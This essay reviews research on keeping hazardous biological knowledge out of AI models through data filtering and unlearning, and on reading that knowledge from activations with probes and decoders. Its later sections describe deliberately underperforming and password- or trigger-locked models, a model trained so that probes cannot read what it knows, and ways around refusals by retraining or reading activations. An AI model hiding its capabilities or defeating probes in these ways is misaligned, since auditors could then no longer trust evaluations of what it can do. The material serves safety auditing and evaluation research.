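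Some objections to secrecy are weaker for this kind of knowledge. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* suggests that nothing can be very dangerous if everyone knows how it works. This is plausible for a trick that people can avoid once they recognise it, but knowing how a pathogen causes disease does not give anyone a vaccine. Beren's demand for evidence that an idea works on real systems does not apply either, because researchers can test a training method by training a model, but nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a finding is hazardous.

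Secrecy still does social harm. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement, quotes people who think secrecy has damaged that work. Advocates who can't fully explain why they want a policy can't invite outsiders to examine their reasoning, and this has made others in biosecurity suspicious. One professor sympathetic to the movement could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss. A research team that asked a government to restrict a biological model because of a finding it refused to describe could expect a similar response.

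## The case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

If a model never learned anything dangerous, the researchers who study its internals have nothing dangerous to publish or keep secret. Supporters of this view want developers to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it directly. Refusal training and filters on answers leave the knowledge inside the model. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, co-wrote a study of data filtering. He said in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

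This holds only if developers can recognise the dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents, and if the model cannot work out the missing knowledge from the rest.

### How filtering works

A developer scores every document in the training data for how hazardous it appears, removes those above a chosen threshold, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Suppose a history of vaccination scores 0.2, a virology textbook 0.6 and instructions for a weapon 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the instructions, while 0.5 removes the textbook too. To measure the filter's effect, researchers train a second model of the same size on unfiltered data and compare the two on the targeted knowledge and on everything else. Training models from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use fairly small models.

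Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones, and tested six scoring methods on them. The best method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a method flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Despite these scores, a filter combining the two slightly raised the trained model's accuracy on hazardous questions. They suspected that this was because real training documents differed from the artificial ones.

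They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survived was:

(30.8 - 25) / (33.7 - 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measured hazardous knowledge, with no significant loss on tests of science, general knowledge, code or prose. But the model had little knowledge to begin with, and anyone reading its internals could still have found some of what the filter targeted.

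The study that Casper was describing came closer to removing the knowledge completely. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first checked every document against a list of terms drawn from biology papers related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed, and a classifier judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list caught, which was about 8% of the main training data.

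The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to answer without seeing the answer options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models given safeguards after training. Filtering was less effective on multiple-choice questions, where a safeguard that scrambles activations related to dangerous topics reduced accuracy further.

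O'Brien and colleagues also tested more directly whether any knowledge remained in the models, by altering the models' activations to bring out correct answers. This failed on the questions without answer options but worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice ones. The researchers suspected that the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options, in which case the method had not recovered any hidden biology knowledge. They did not establish this, and they noted that little research had examined how a model that lacks some knowledge differs internally from one that only appears to lack it.

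A model that lacks dangerous facts may still understand them when it is given them. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

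### Filtering biological models

Developers of biological models have fewer safeguards besides filtering, because these models cannot refuse a question. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 1.4% of biological models other than large language models had any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights.

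Evo 2 is a prominent example. It was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, from BioNews, reported that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for viruses that infect humans.

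That is good evidence about what Evo 2 can write, but weaker evidence about what it contains. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that its representations still carried modest signals about properties of the excluded viruses, though they did not think anyone could readily exploit them. Some of the signal may also have come from the labelled examples used to train the probe rather than from the model. Still, the result counts against the claim that no reading method can recover knowledge about something a developer has filtered out of the training data.

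Researchers also can't tell how much of Evo 2's weakness on viruses comes from the filter, because they have no unfiltered version to compare it with. In October 2026, a team led by researchers at the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported an experiment that allows this comparison for ESM-2, a widely used protein model (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They trained versions of ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on all the data and others on data from which they had removed viral proteins, using four filters of increasing breadth. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and the broadest removed every viral protein and its close relatives (4.8%).

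The team tested three abilities. In the first test, the model had to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. For viral proteins, the 650-million-parameter model with the broadest filter gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability, on geometric average, than the unfiltered version did. The narrowest filter caused a drop of about 10%, so most of the effect came from a very small part of the data. For non-viral proteins, the change was below 1% at every model size.

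In another test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071, or 36% as much, in models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement. Filtering therefore made a bigger difference in larger models, which would otherwise have learned more about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

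For the last test, the researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's internal numbers which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering reduced the probe's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly improved it on non-viral ones. The probe could still read some information about viral proteins, which makes sense if all proteins fold by much the same rules.

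The effect behind these averages varied a good deal between virus families. A single family accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss in predicting hidden amino acids, and was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. The unfiltered models had also performed best on this family. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 is fairly poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models.

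A modest amount of further training on the kind of data the filter had removed restored nearly all of the lost abilities. The AI Security Institute's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable against such fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the relevant data. They trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. Their tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind.

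### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) take the opposite approach in *Mark, Don't Erase*, arguing that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it is supposed to withhold. A model that has learned only to refuse tends to reject harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones, such as basic questions about virology.

Their method, Token Inoculation, also begins by scoring text. Sentences that score above a threshold stay in the training data, with a special marker in front of them. The researchers then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so customers who ask these questions get refusals.

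In a model with 14 billion parameters, Token Inoculation cut accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model declined to choose. Accuracy on harmless subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut accuracy on the hazardous questions further, to 1.9%, but it also cut accuracy on the harmless subjects to 47.9%. When the model trained with Token Inoculation had to write out its answers, it refused only 88% of the hazardous questions, and it also refused 30% of the harmless virology questions.

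Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by varying how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 training runs).

The method used by Lee and colleagues leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Training adjusted the weights until the model could produce hazardous answers after the marker. Leaving the marker out later does not change those weights, but only makes the model more likely to refuse than to answer. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights private, and they exclude adversaries who have them. Chen and colleagues had already objected to a similar technique, in which labels on training documents steer a model's later behaviour, because the model still learns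 the harmful knowledge and a clever prompt might bring it out. Someone with access to the model's internals could also be able to extract it.

Maiwald and colleagues describe a compromise in which a developer confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model's weights during training, then deletes that part before releasing the model to the public. Trusted users would get the complete model. The method works only to the extent that hazardous knowledge can be separated from other knowledge.

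### Harmless and hazardous science overlap

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) explains why hazardous knowledge is difficult to separate from harmless knowledge. Someone designing a vaccine and someone making a virus more dangerous use the same technical vocabulary, so a model that learns by predicting the next word represents their work in similar ways. Its early and middle layers build general concepts that both tasks need, and the tasks diverge mainly in later layers. Models also store more features than their activations have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts share components. Ronchetti proposes an unlearning method that changes only what the harmless tasks do not use. However, Ronchetti chose pairs of prompts to define what counted as harmless or hazardous, and did not measure how far apart the two were in the model.

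Lee and colleagues measured how much hazardous and ordinary biology questions overlap in one model's activations. They reduced the activations for each question to two dimensions and drew a boundary around 90% of the hazardous questions. The boundary also enclosed 43% of the questions from an ordinary virology test.

Because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, filtering out dangerous knowledge also removes some that is useful. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters did most of their damage in chemistry and biology. The threshold they chose avoided this damage but left most of the measured hazardous knowledge in place. Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins with almost no effect on other proteins, but a model that predicts viral mutations badly is also less useful to people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs.

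Some developers have decided that excluding dangerous data isn't worth the loss. The models in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* learned from data that included human pathogens. Their developers argue that the models pose much less risk than Evo because they produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers for use in later analysis, instead of new sequences. This argument is reasonable as far as outputs are concerned, but an embedding is typically an activation from the model, so the developers are giving users the same material that interpretability researchers study.

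The overlap between hazardous and ordinary biology also weakens the claim that a filtered model contains nothing dangerous to extract. If hazardous biology depends largely on ordinary biology, a model that has learned the ordinary part already has much of what it needs to predict the rest. This could explain why Evo 2's representations carried signals about viruses that were not in its training data.

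### What a filter cannot anticipate

Developers build filters from known hazards. O'Brien and colleagues took their list of terms from existing papers, and Maiwald and colleagues relied on a database that records which proteins come from viruses. An undiscovered fact appears in no document, so no filter can remove it, but a model might still infer it by combining many harmless documents. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises this problem for models like Evo 2, which learn from too much data for ordinary review to show what a model might infer from it.

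The protein experiments partly support both sides. Models trained on no viral proteins still got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, presumably because they were learning general rules from other proteins (including non-viral relatives of some viral ones). But when the researchers removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at predictions for those groups and not for others. Maiwald and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that a model needs data from a viral family to become good at predictions for that family. However, they tested predictions that laboratories could already check, in models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether a much larger model could discover something new.

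This gap matters more for people who read a model's internals than for people who ask it questions. A known fact that a filter removes is usually still in the scientific literature, where a determined person may find it without a model. But microscope AI is supposed to provide discoveries that exist only in a model's weights.

Filtering is even less suited to capability insights. A developer could remove papers on training methods, as Chen and colleagues propose doing with papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage people, but a model can also learn methods that its training data doesn't describe. The small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add with sines and cosines only from sums and their answers, so no filter could have kept it from learning that method without removing the arithmetic.

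## Whether safeguards on answers also cover what a model holds inside

Filtering training data leaves some hazardous knowledge in most models, so developers also add safeguards after training. Many of these, such as refusal training and answer filters, limit what the model outputs but do little to change its activations. How well they protect hazardous knowledge therefore depends on who can see those activations.

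### Who can see activations

| Person | What they can see | Does a safeguard on answers protect the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| User of a chat service | Answers only | Yes, unless the user finds a way around it |
| User of a hosted inspection tool, such as Neuronpedia | Features or activations, for the models and layers the site offers | Not for those layers |
| User of a model that returns embeddings | Typically one activation for each input | Not for that activation |
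| Outside auditor | Answers, plus internals if the developer allows it | Only if the auditor gets no internal access |
| Anyone with a copy of the weights, including everyone who downloads an open-weight model | Every activation, for any input | No |
| Developer's staff with access to the weights | Every activation, for any input | No |

Refusals and filters act on a model's answers, which a chat user needs in order to get dangerous knowledge from it. Someone who has the weights can get around these safeguards by running the model without the filter, recording its activations on a question it refuses, and stopping before it produces any text. They can also retrain it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning in computer security, rates the suppression of answers as a defence only against people who cannot see inside the model, and only under ordinary conditions.

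### Withholding knowledge and removing it

Refusal training can stop a model from giving any hazardous answers and still leave all of that information inside it. Unlearning aims to remove the information, so if it succeeded completely, it would protect against people who read the model's activations as well as people who ask it questions.

The survey describes three degrees of success. In the weakest, the model stops giving the unwanted answers but may still hold the knowledge. In the next, its representations of that knowledge become weaker. In the strongest, neither the answers nor the representations contain anything from the removed data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) sets a similar ideal, in which the model's weights share almost no information with the data it should forget.

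Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), mainly target what the model outputs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the chosen text. NPO treats the unwanted answers as ones the model should avoid. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations, training the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a random direction while activations for other text stay roughly as they were.

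Wrong answers alone cannot show how far a method has succeeded, because a model that holds the correct answer but does not output it can give the same wrong reply as a model that never learned it.

### A test for answers a model recognises

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to tell these two cases apart with a method called Probe of Internal Recognition. It adapts the Concealed Information Test from forensics, in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

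The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, Dingeto records the activation at the last token of every option, then subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one. The recognition direction, w, is the average of these differences:

w = average over questions of (x_correct - average of x_wrong)

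Suppose activations had only two entries and two questions gave the differences (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then w is their average, (1.5, 0.5). For a new question, the probe scores each option by taking the dot product of its activation with w, as other linear probes do. Four options with activations (1, 0), (0, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1) score 1.5, 1.0, 3.5 and 2.0, so the probe picks the third.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. A probe identified the answer they were concealing with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. In Gemma 2, the model Dingeto studied most, the signal was strongest around layer 24 of 43 and faded almost completely near the output.

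The probe also worked on models that other training had made less forthcoming. It scored 0.85 on a model trained to answer correctly only after a trigger, 0.93 on a model that other researchers had built to require a password, and 0.90 on a model with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles activations on chosen topics. The last result should concern developers, because circuit breaking acts inside the model and still left the answers readable. The probe did worst on a model trained to imitate a less capable one, where it found 63% of the concealed answers.

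RMU, by contrast, cut the probe's accuracy on Gemma 2 from 0.85 to 0.39, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition of cybersecurity answers fell to 0.34. Recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology answers and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry answers, but both remained readable. Results were less consistent for models that others had unlearned. On Qwen 2.5, RMU and NPO both brought recognition of biology answers close to the level for unknown questions, but on Zephyr, another open-weight model, recognition fell from 0.91 only to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO.

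On this evidence, the probe can distinguish knowledge a model withholds from knowledge that has been erased. However, Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if a little further training would.

### Evidence that unlearned knowledge remains

Other researchers have found plenty of information in models that had supposedly forgotten it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, first showed mathematically how this can happen. A language model's last step turns an activation, R, into a score for every possible next token, using a table of weights, W, and an offset, b:

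scores = WR + b

The model then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 3 (about 67%, 24% and 9%). If moving the activation in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities do not change, so a fact encoded along that direction is present in the activation but does not affect the answer.

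Reisizadeh and colleagues expressed this as two bounds, in which I stands for the amount of information one quantity carries about another:

I(secret; output) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(secret; activation) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is how far the secret moves the activation along the direction, Var(μ) and N(μ) are two measures of how much μ varies, and τ² is the amount of random noise. ε measures how unevenly the scores respond to the movement and appears only in the first bound. An unlearning method that drives ε to zero therefore stops the output from revealing anything about the secret but leaves the information in the activation unchanged. The proof shows that this is possible, but not that any existing method does it.

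To find out, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder at each layer of several unlearned models. Each decoder was a new version of the model's last step, trained to write out the answers from that layer's activations. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and answers the model was supposed to forget, and tested it on the other 20%. In one harmless example about a celebrity's party, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year as 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 correctly gave 2005.

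The pattern held across three public test sets. Three methods had reduced a model's word-for-word recall of news articles from 56.3 to between 0 and 0.3, but the decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text. For hazardous biology, the researchers used WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and another language model graded how much each reply gave away. RMU had looked best on the original multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy was 31.2%, lower than the 41.6% and 42.5% for two versions of NPO. With the decoders, however, RMU leaked substantially more than either version of NPO.

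Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used TOFU, a test set of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then make it unlearn some of them, so they know exactly where its knowledge of them came from. Goel and colleagues looked for a different trace by training probes to tell from an activation whether a text was among those the model was supposed to forget. They then estimated the model's residual knowledge, meaning the part of this information it held both before and after unlearning.

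A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. In Llama, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without those authors had 0.002 bits. These estimates are low by design, so the true amounts could be larger.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. The researchers taught models about the authors in the TOFU dataset, then trained them to say they did not know the answers for 1% of those authors. This barely changed activations in the early and middle layers. Most of the change was in the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to unlearn some other authors and measured the average change in its activations. Subtracting that change from the original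 unlearned model's activations restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. These are best cases, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions. The correction contained no information about the forgotten authors, so the answers must have come from the model.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that used the word "erased" for different things.

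| | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data for the probe | Other questions the model knows | 80% of the forgotten questions, with answers | Texts labelled as forgotten or not |
| Task | Pick the correct answer | Write the answer | Say whether a text was one to forget |
| Candidate answers supplied? | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Unlearning methods | RMU, NPO | RMU, NPO and four others | RMU, NPO and three others |
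| Knowledge counts as erased if | The probe does no better than on unknown questions | The decoder cannot write the answer | The activations do not reveal which texts were forgotten |
| Result for RMU | Nearly or fully erased | Leaks more than other methods on biology | Smallest residue of the five |

Goel and colleagues' results are broadly compatible with Dingeto's, since both found that RMU removes more than methods aimed at the output. The 0.08 bits that RMU left behind are information about whether the model had once trained on a text, and a model could keep a trace of training on an author's biography without keeping the author's birthplace. Xiang and colleagues did not test RMU, so their evidence that knowledge remains hidden applies to other kinds of unlearning. Xiang's and Goel's teams also both removed facts that the models had only recently learned, which may be stored differently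 from biology learned throughout the original training.

The conflict between Dingeto and Reisizadeh and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both tested RMU on Zephyr. The decoder may recover more than Dingeto's probe because the probe uses a single direction, while a decoder can combine information from all of them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* supports this explanation, reporting that unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which activations vary most and leaves the minor ones almost untouched. A fact could therefore vanish from the direction Dingeto's probe uses and survive in others.

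The other possibility is that the decoder learned some of the answers itself. Recognising a correct answer among four is normally easier than writing it from nothing, so it is odd that the decoder succeeds at writing answers when the probe fails at recognising them. The decoder also saw most of the forgotten answers during training, and it is large, with one weight for every combination of a vocabulary item and an activation entry, or more than 100 million in a model of Zephyr's size. TOFU has 20 questions about each author. Unless all of an author's questions went into the same part of the split, a decoder could learn about the author from some of them and use that to answer the rest.

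### Whether a probe reads the model or its own training data

A trained probe could be learning the task itself instead of detecting what the model represents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which train an identical probe on labels unrelated to the knowledge in question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. The study therefore reports selectivity, which is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 has a selectivity of only 0.10 if its control reaches 0.70.

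*Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists four comparisons, each ruling out a different explanation for a probe's success. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it does on a meaningless task. Replacing the activations with random numbers shows how much it can fit by chance. A probe that sees only which words are present shows whether the wording alone reveals the answer, and a probe on an untrained model shows what can be read before the model has learned anything.

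Dingeto's probe passes the most important of these checks. It is a single direction computed from other questions, so it cannot store the answer to a new one. The wording did not reveal the answers either. On a model trained to underperform, the probe found 82% of the hidden answers, while a method using only the text found 30%. A direction computed from ten questions with known answers worked nearly as well as one computed from 160.

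To address this problem, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to separate passages that a model had memorised from paraphrases it had not, then tested the probe on a passage the probe had never seen. They subtracted the score of a second probe that only had to tell two sets of paraphrases apart. An advantage of 0.19 to 0.35 remained in the three models they tested. An untrained network also showed an average advantage of 0.188, more than half of the 0.323 in the trained version of the same network. The two networks differed across layers, with the advantage disappearing by the last layer of the untrained network and peaking in the middle of the trained one. But without the untrained network as a control, a study would have counted the trained network's entire advantage as memory.

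For unlearning, the best control is to train the same probe on a model that never saw the forgotten data. If a decoder answers 40% of questions from an unlearned model and 35% from one that never learned the facts, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be knowledge that unlearning left behind. Goel and colleagues included such a model, so their evidence of leftover knowledge is convincing even though the amount is small. Rupa and Andy used something close to this control in a small network. They took a model that had memorised some secrets and trained it to imitate one that never had, until it no longer recited them. Their probe still scored 0.922 on the imitator, compared with at most 0.661 on the model that never knew the secrets.

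Reisizadeh and colleagues did not report this control. Their decoders did recover less from a model they had trained specifically to resist them, so the results depend at least partly on what the activations contain. But that training could also have removed ordinary information that a decoder needs to apply what it has learned. Their finding that RMU leaks hazardous biology is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not yet establish how much of that knowledge remains in the model.

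Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure unlearning without training a probe. They use one model that learned the facts, one that never did, and one that unlearned them. They first copy one layer's activations from the model that never learned a fact into the model that knows it, and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Then they do the same with activations from the unlearned model. If the first copy lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.0 and the second by 0.5, unlearning has erased 25% of the fact at that layer. They average this fraction over the layers, weighting each by how much of the fact it encodes, to get a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

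The score gave sensible results on models with known training histories. Models that had never seen half of the relevant data scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The score also separated 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not, with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. However, these tests used one-billion-parameter models and facts about invented authors, and the method needs a second model trained without the data.

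Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, consider such a model too expensive to be a practical standard and conclude that there is no definitive way to check what a model knows. They instead compare a model's activations on each question with its activations on a version that omits the subject's name. They expect the differences to point the same way for a familiar subject and to scatter for an unknown one. This method separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU authors in all ten models they tested. However, TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so their 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, and the differences may scatter partly because the subjects differ.

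The models needed for this comparison are expensive to train, but they already exist for hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models with and without filtering biological threats out of the training data. Running the same decoder on their filtered model and on a copy of the unfiltered model that has undergone unlearning would show how much of the decoder's success comes from its own training data.

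### Using probes to audit models

The methods that could expose dangerous knowledge can also reveal when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Dingeto's detector subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. In the earlier example, if the model picks the second option, the result is 3.5 - 1.0 = 2.5, a sign that it recognised a better answer.

On Dingeto's own underperforming model, the detector separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a method that used only the model's outputs. The detector's result is too weak to settle an individual case. On the password-locked model, it reached 0.892, or 0.929 when combined with the outputs. Internal access helped most when a model gave wrong answers confidently. In a separate test comparing concealed with honest answers, the output-only method fell from 0.99 to 0.68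 as the model's confidence rose, while the detector stayed near 0.95.

An auditor may not know which subject to ask about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how to find out by comparing a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after extra training. An AI agent given these comparisons was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Unlearning is also extra training on a narrow subject, so an outsider might be able to use the same comparison to identify what a developer had tried to remove, if the developer released the model both before and after unlearning.

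Goel and colleagues show how an audit can guide further safeguards. The residue they measured correlated with how easily further training restored the forgotten knowledge (0.60 to 0.71 across three model families). They also used their probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the probes on the original and unlearned models give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a question concerns forgotten material, the risk is:

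risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 - |p₁ - p₂|)

Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a risk of 0.82, so the model declines. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17 give a risk of 0.12, because unlearning has apparently worked. This method made RMU more effective on TOFU with little loss of the model's general ability. But it is another safeguard on answers, so it does not stop someone from reading the activations.

Auditors can also mistake a changed signal for a missing one. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that memorised and ordinary passages looked alike along the direction their probe used. A newly trained probe then had an accuracy of 0 at the deepest layer. Reversing its answers would make every one correct, but an auditor might take the score as proof of erasure. Dingeto's result for RMU does not have this problem, because a reversed signal would have pushed accuracy well below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

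Training a model against a probe also makes that probe less useful as a test. Rupa and Andy's method constrained activations only at the last token, and a probe that averaged over all tokens could still identify memorised passages with up to 0.955 accuracy. When they constrained the average too, a simple probe's accuracy fell to 0.548 at one middle layer, but the best of several more complex probes still reached 0.789.

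A model can even learn to defeat a whole set of probes while keeping its knowledge. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly after a trigger, answer wrongly without it, and show no recognition in the activations that the probe reads. With the trigger, it still answered 71% of questions correctly. Without it, recognition fell to 0.34, against 0.31 for unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. An earlier version of the work had reported that a fixed probe could still read this model, but Dingeto withdrew the claim after finding that the probe had been tested on its own training questions. The model's knowledge was still detectable from its answers. Without the trigger, it was right only 11% of the time, far below chance, so it was still working out the correct answers internally in order to avoid them.

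## How usable knowledge read from internals is, compared with a model's answers

A probe can show that a model still holds a dangerous fact without giving anyone a way to use it. Reading a model's internals adds hazard only to the extent that it lets someone do things they could not do with the model's answers and the open literature. If a textbook explains the fact, the added hazard is close to zero, however clearly the model's activations encode it.

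A comparison between knowledge read from a model's internals and the model's answers should include answers that someone could get with a little effort. If refusal training is an open-weight language model's only safeguard, reading its activations adds little, because retraining the model to answer is easier and gives a more useful result. Reading activations adds more when retraining fails to elicit an answer, or when the model can't answer in words, as with models of proteins or DNA.

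AI developers make a similar comparison before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of how much Beam helped novices plan a dangerous biological task. Reflection compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3, to estimate how much risk the release would add.

### Four levels of knowledge

Actionability is how far a piece of knowledge lets a person do something they could not do before. It depends heavily on the knowledge's form. Suppose a model has learned how to make a pottery glaze that does not crack. Researchers might get four kinds of knowledge from its internals, listed from least to most usable.

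| What researchers read | Example | What a potter would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Topic label | A feature responds to text about cracked glazes | Any idea of how to prevent cracks |
| Recognition of a right answer | A probe picks the right amount of silica from four options | The rest of the recipe, and a source of options |
| Testable hypothesis | Glazes with more silica crack less | The right amount, and evidence that it works |
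| Working procedure | A complete recipe and firing schedule | Materials, a kiln and practice |

A topic label may satisfy an auditor, since it shows that the model distinguishes a dangerous subject from others, but an attacker can learn very little from it. A hypothesis may be only one sentence long, but people can pass it on and test it without seeing the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered a working algorithm from a small network, though it was for arithmetic that everyone could already do.

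### What recognising an answer is worth

Choosing one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits of information, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single it out. A probe that is sometimes wrong supplies less. If it picks the right option 85% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong option gets 5%, and the average information per question is:

2 - [0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05)] ≈ 2 - 0.85 = 1.15 bits

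The part in brackets is the uncertainty that remains after the probe has chosen an answer. At 30% accuracy it is about 1.99 bits, so the probe supplies only about 0.01 bits and is almost useless, even though it beats the 25% expected from guessing. Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition identified concealed answers with 70% to 87% accuracy, or about 0.64 to 1.24 bits per question if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers.

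A written answer can carry much more information than a single probe reading. Suppose a recipe has ten steps, with four plausible ways to do each. That makes 4^10, or about a million, possible versions, so a chat model that correctly writes out the whole recipe supplies 20 bits of information in one answer. A probe that is 85% accurate on each step has about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of getting all ten right, assuming its errors are independent. That is much worse than a correct written recipe, but far better than guessing. Using a probe to recognize correct steps is therefore most useful to someone who already has a nearly complete procedure and needs to settle the remaining choices.

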